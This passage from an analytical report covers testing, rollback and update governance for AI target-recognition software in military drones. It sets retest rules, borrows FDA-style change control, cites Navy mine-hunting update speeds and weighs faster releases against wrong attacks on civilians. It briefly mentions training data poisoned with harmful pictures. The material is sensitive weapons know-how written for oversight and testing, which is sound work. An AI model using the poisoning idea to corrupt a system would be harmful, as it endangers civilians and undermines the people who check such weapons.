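The unit has to restart its count of wrong attacks after each release. With 20 random checks a week, it needs about six weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%. If the company releases a version every week, each version will get only about 20 checks before it is replaced. Pooling checks across versions may show that the software is getting worse, but not which update caused it. A programme therefore depends more on its regression tests when it updates more often.

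Each drone should also carry the last approved version, so the unit can return to it without a download. Commanders should set the conditions for this rollback in advance and practise it. The old version may not work with a camera fitted since. Crews also need to know that harvesters are a problem again. If poisoned pictures caused the fault, the company has to go back to a version from before those pictures arrived, which it can identify only if it recorded what data went into each version. For an agent that stores notes, restoring the old model isn't enough, because the faulty version's notes will remain.

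### How much to retest

The Department of Defense guidebook for AI testing says that a changed model may need validating again, depending on the change, and that programmes should plan to recertify compliance with Directive 3000.09. It doesn't say how much testing each kind of change needs. A programme could use a rule like the following.

| Change | What may break | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
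| Confidence threshold | The balance between false alarms and missed targets | Recalculate the results for every condition from stored scores; repeat the crew trial if the number or mix of proposals changes |
| New training data | Any existing skill | The full regression set, picture by picture; deception tests; a crew trial with the new errors |
| New sensor | Every result that depends on the old one | All of the above, with new pictures for every condition; bench tests; live flights |
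| New base model | Anything | The whole test programme, as for a new system |
| New use | The meaning of an error, even if the software is the same | A new condition grid, operational test, legal review and fielding decision |

A base model is a large general model that a developer adapts for a particular job. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that when developers replace a language model's base model, the new version gets some questions wrong that the old one got right, and that this happens more often when the overall improvement is small. An update that barely raises the average score may therefore need closer inspection than one that raises it a lot.

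Testers who recorded their live flights can reuse some of that evidence by running the video through the new version and checking whether its labels are still right. This works for a recogniser that only labels what the camera shows, but not for a drone that steers by its own labels, since a different label would have sent it somewhere else and produced different video.

Automation makes frequent retesting practical. In *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD*, Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), who work for the drone maker General Atomics, describe a system that automatically tests every software change, first by component and then in simulated missions. They estimate that it cuts the steps people must perform by 80% to 90%. The manufacturer's estimate doesn't measure how many faults the tests find. Simulated missions also leave out how people react. Air & Space Forces Magazine's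 *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved a dogfighting program from a simulator to a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of the novel behaviour that had excited its developers.

The guidebook warns that AI programmes have to keep the test teams and equipment that an ordinary programme might cut after fielding.

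### Approving changes in advance

Software that reads medical scans also needs updates, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without submitting a new application for each one.

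A plan for the drone might allow retraining on new pictures of farm vehicles, provided the camera, region and use stay the same. It could require that accuracy fall by no more than two percentage points in any condition, that the system not start labeling any civilian vehicle in the regression set a "tank", and that crews catch at least 70% of the new errors. The August update would fail, despite its higher overall score, because its accuracy fell too far at the edge of a wood.

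The main benefit of the FDA's approach carries over to war, since officials set the limits on updates before anyone is desperate for a particular one. Other parts carry over badly. Unlike a tumour, an enemy changes its appearance once a system has learned to find it, so a plan written in the spring may not cover the update a unit needs in August. A unit may never learn what it destroyed, whereas a hospital can often find out later what a patient had. A military official may also share the commander's deadline, while the FDA doesn't depend on the devices it regulates.

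Update plans are safest when they cover changes that make a weapon more cautious, such as a higher confidence threshold or a smaller search area. Soldiers can still die if the weapon misses a real threat, but these changes are less likely to create new kinds of wrong attack. A change that adds a new target class should go back to the official who approved the weapon.

### How fast militaries update

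The best public figures come from the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the software that underwater drones use to find mines. Mine-hunting models need frequent changes because the seabed in the Red Sea, for example, looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, as an official of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) says on a page by Latent AI, one of the suppliers. The DIU, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, found that an update took a few days instead of the earlier six months, according to Verdict. During an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent out the results, according to a Navy officer quoted by ExecutiveBiz.

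Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives more detailed figures: retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the underwater drones fell from six months to six days. Domino, the supplier, won a contract in 2026 worth up to $99.7 million to expand the project, according to Baird Maritime's *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system*. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, citing Reuters, reports that the Navy intends to use the technology in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined.

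These figures show how quickly the models were updated, but not how much of the six days was spent on testing or how many mines the updated models found and missed. False alarms also matter less in mine-hunting than in an attack on a vehicle, because a mistaken detection leads to a second look at the seabed. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long it takes to update Ukrainian drone software, even though Ukraine's developers have large collections of combat video to train on.

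### Updating too slowly or without a test

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's AI centre, expects wartime updates within "hours and days, not months and years". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that a model without regular updates becomes outdated, and that the enemy will corrupt it until it is worse than having no AI. He also warned that rushing systems out to keep up with China is risky.

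A hypothetical unit makes 200 attacks a week. New decoys have raised its share of wrong attacks from 2% to 6%, or eight extra wrong attacks a week, and an update would bring the share back to 2%. Testing the update for two weeks before release would mean 16 extra wrong attacks. Releasing it at once avoids those, but there is a 10% chance that the update has a fault that makes 20% of attacks wrong. The test would have found this fault. Without the test, the fault would add 36 wrong attacks a week until the unit's random checks had found six wrong attacks and triggered a rollback.

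| Random checks a week | Weeks until the sixth wrong attack | Extra wrong attacks if the update is faulty | Average, with a 10% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 216 | 21.6 |

Immediate release leads to fewer wrong attacks on average than the 16 from waiting if there are 20 checks a week, but more if there are only five. Both options also require time to repair a fault, which the table leaves out.

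It also counts all wrong attacks equally. An attack on a decoy wastes a munition, while a system with a faulty update might attack buses. If a third of the 54 extra attacks hit civilians, the commander would weigh 16 wasted munitions against a one-in-ten chance of 18 attacks on civilians. Many commanders who would accept the first table's result would then wait.

A unit seldom has to choose between testing an update for two weeks and not testing it at all. Comparing the two versions on stored pictures may take only hours, so no emergency justifies skipping it. Live test flights take longer, but the unit can run them while one battalion tries the new version and the others avoid areas with the new decoys.

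Shanahan suggests training people to test AI within combat units, so that updates don't always have to go back to a central test organisation during a war. They would know the local conditions and could work quickly. But one unit sees only a small part of the condition grid, and its testers might approve a fix for harvesters without noticing that it makes the system perform worse at the edge of a wood 200 kilometres away. They would also serve under the commander who wants the update. An army could let them stop or roll back a version on their own authority, but require the central regression test before they release a new one.
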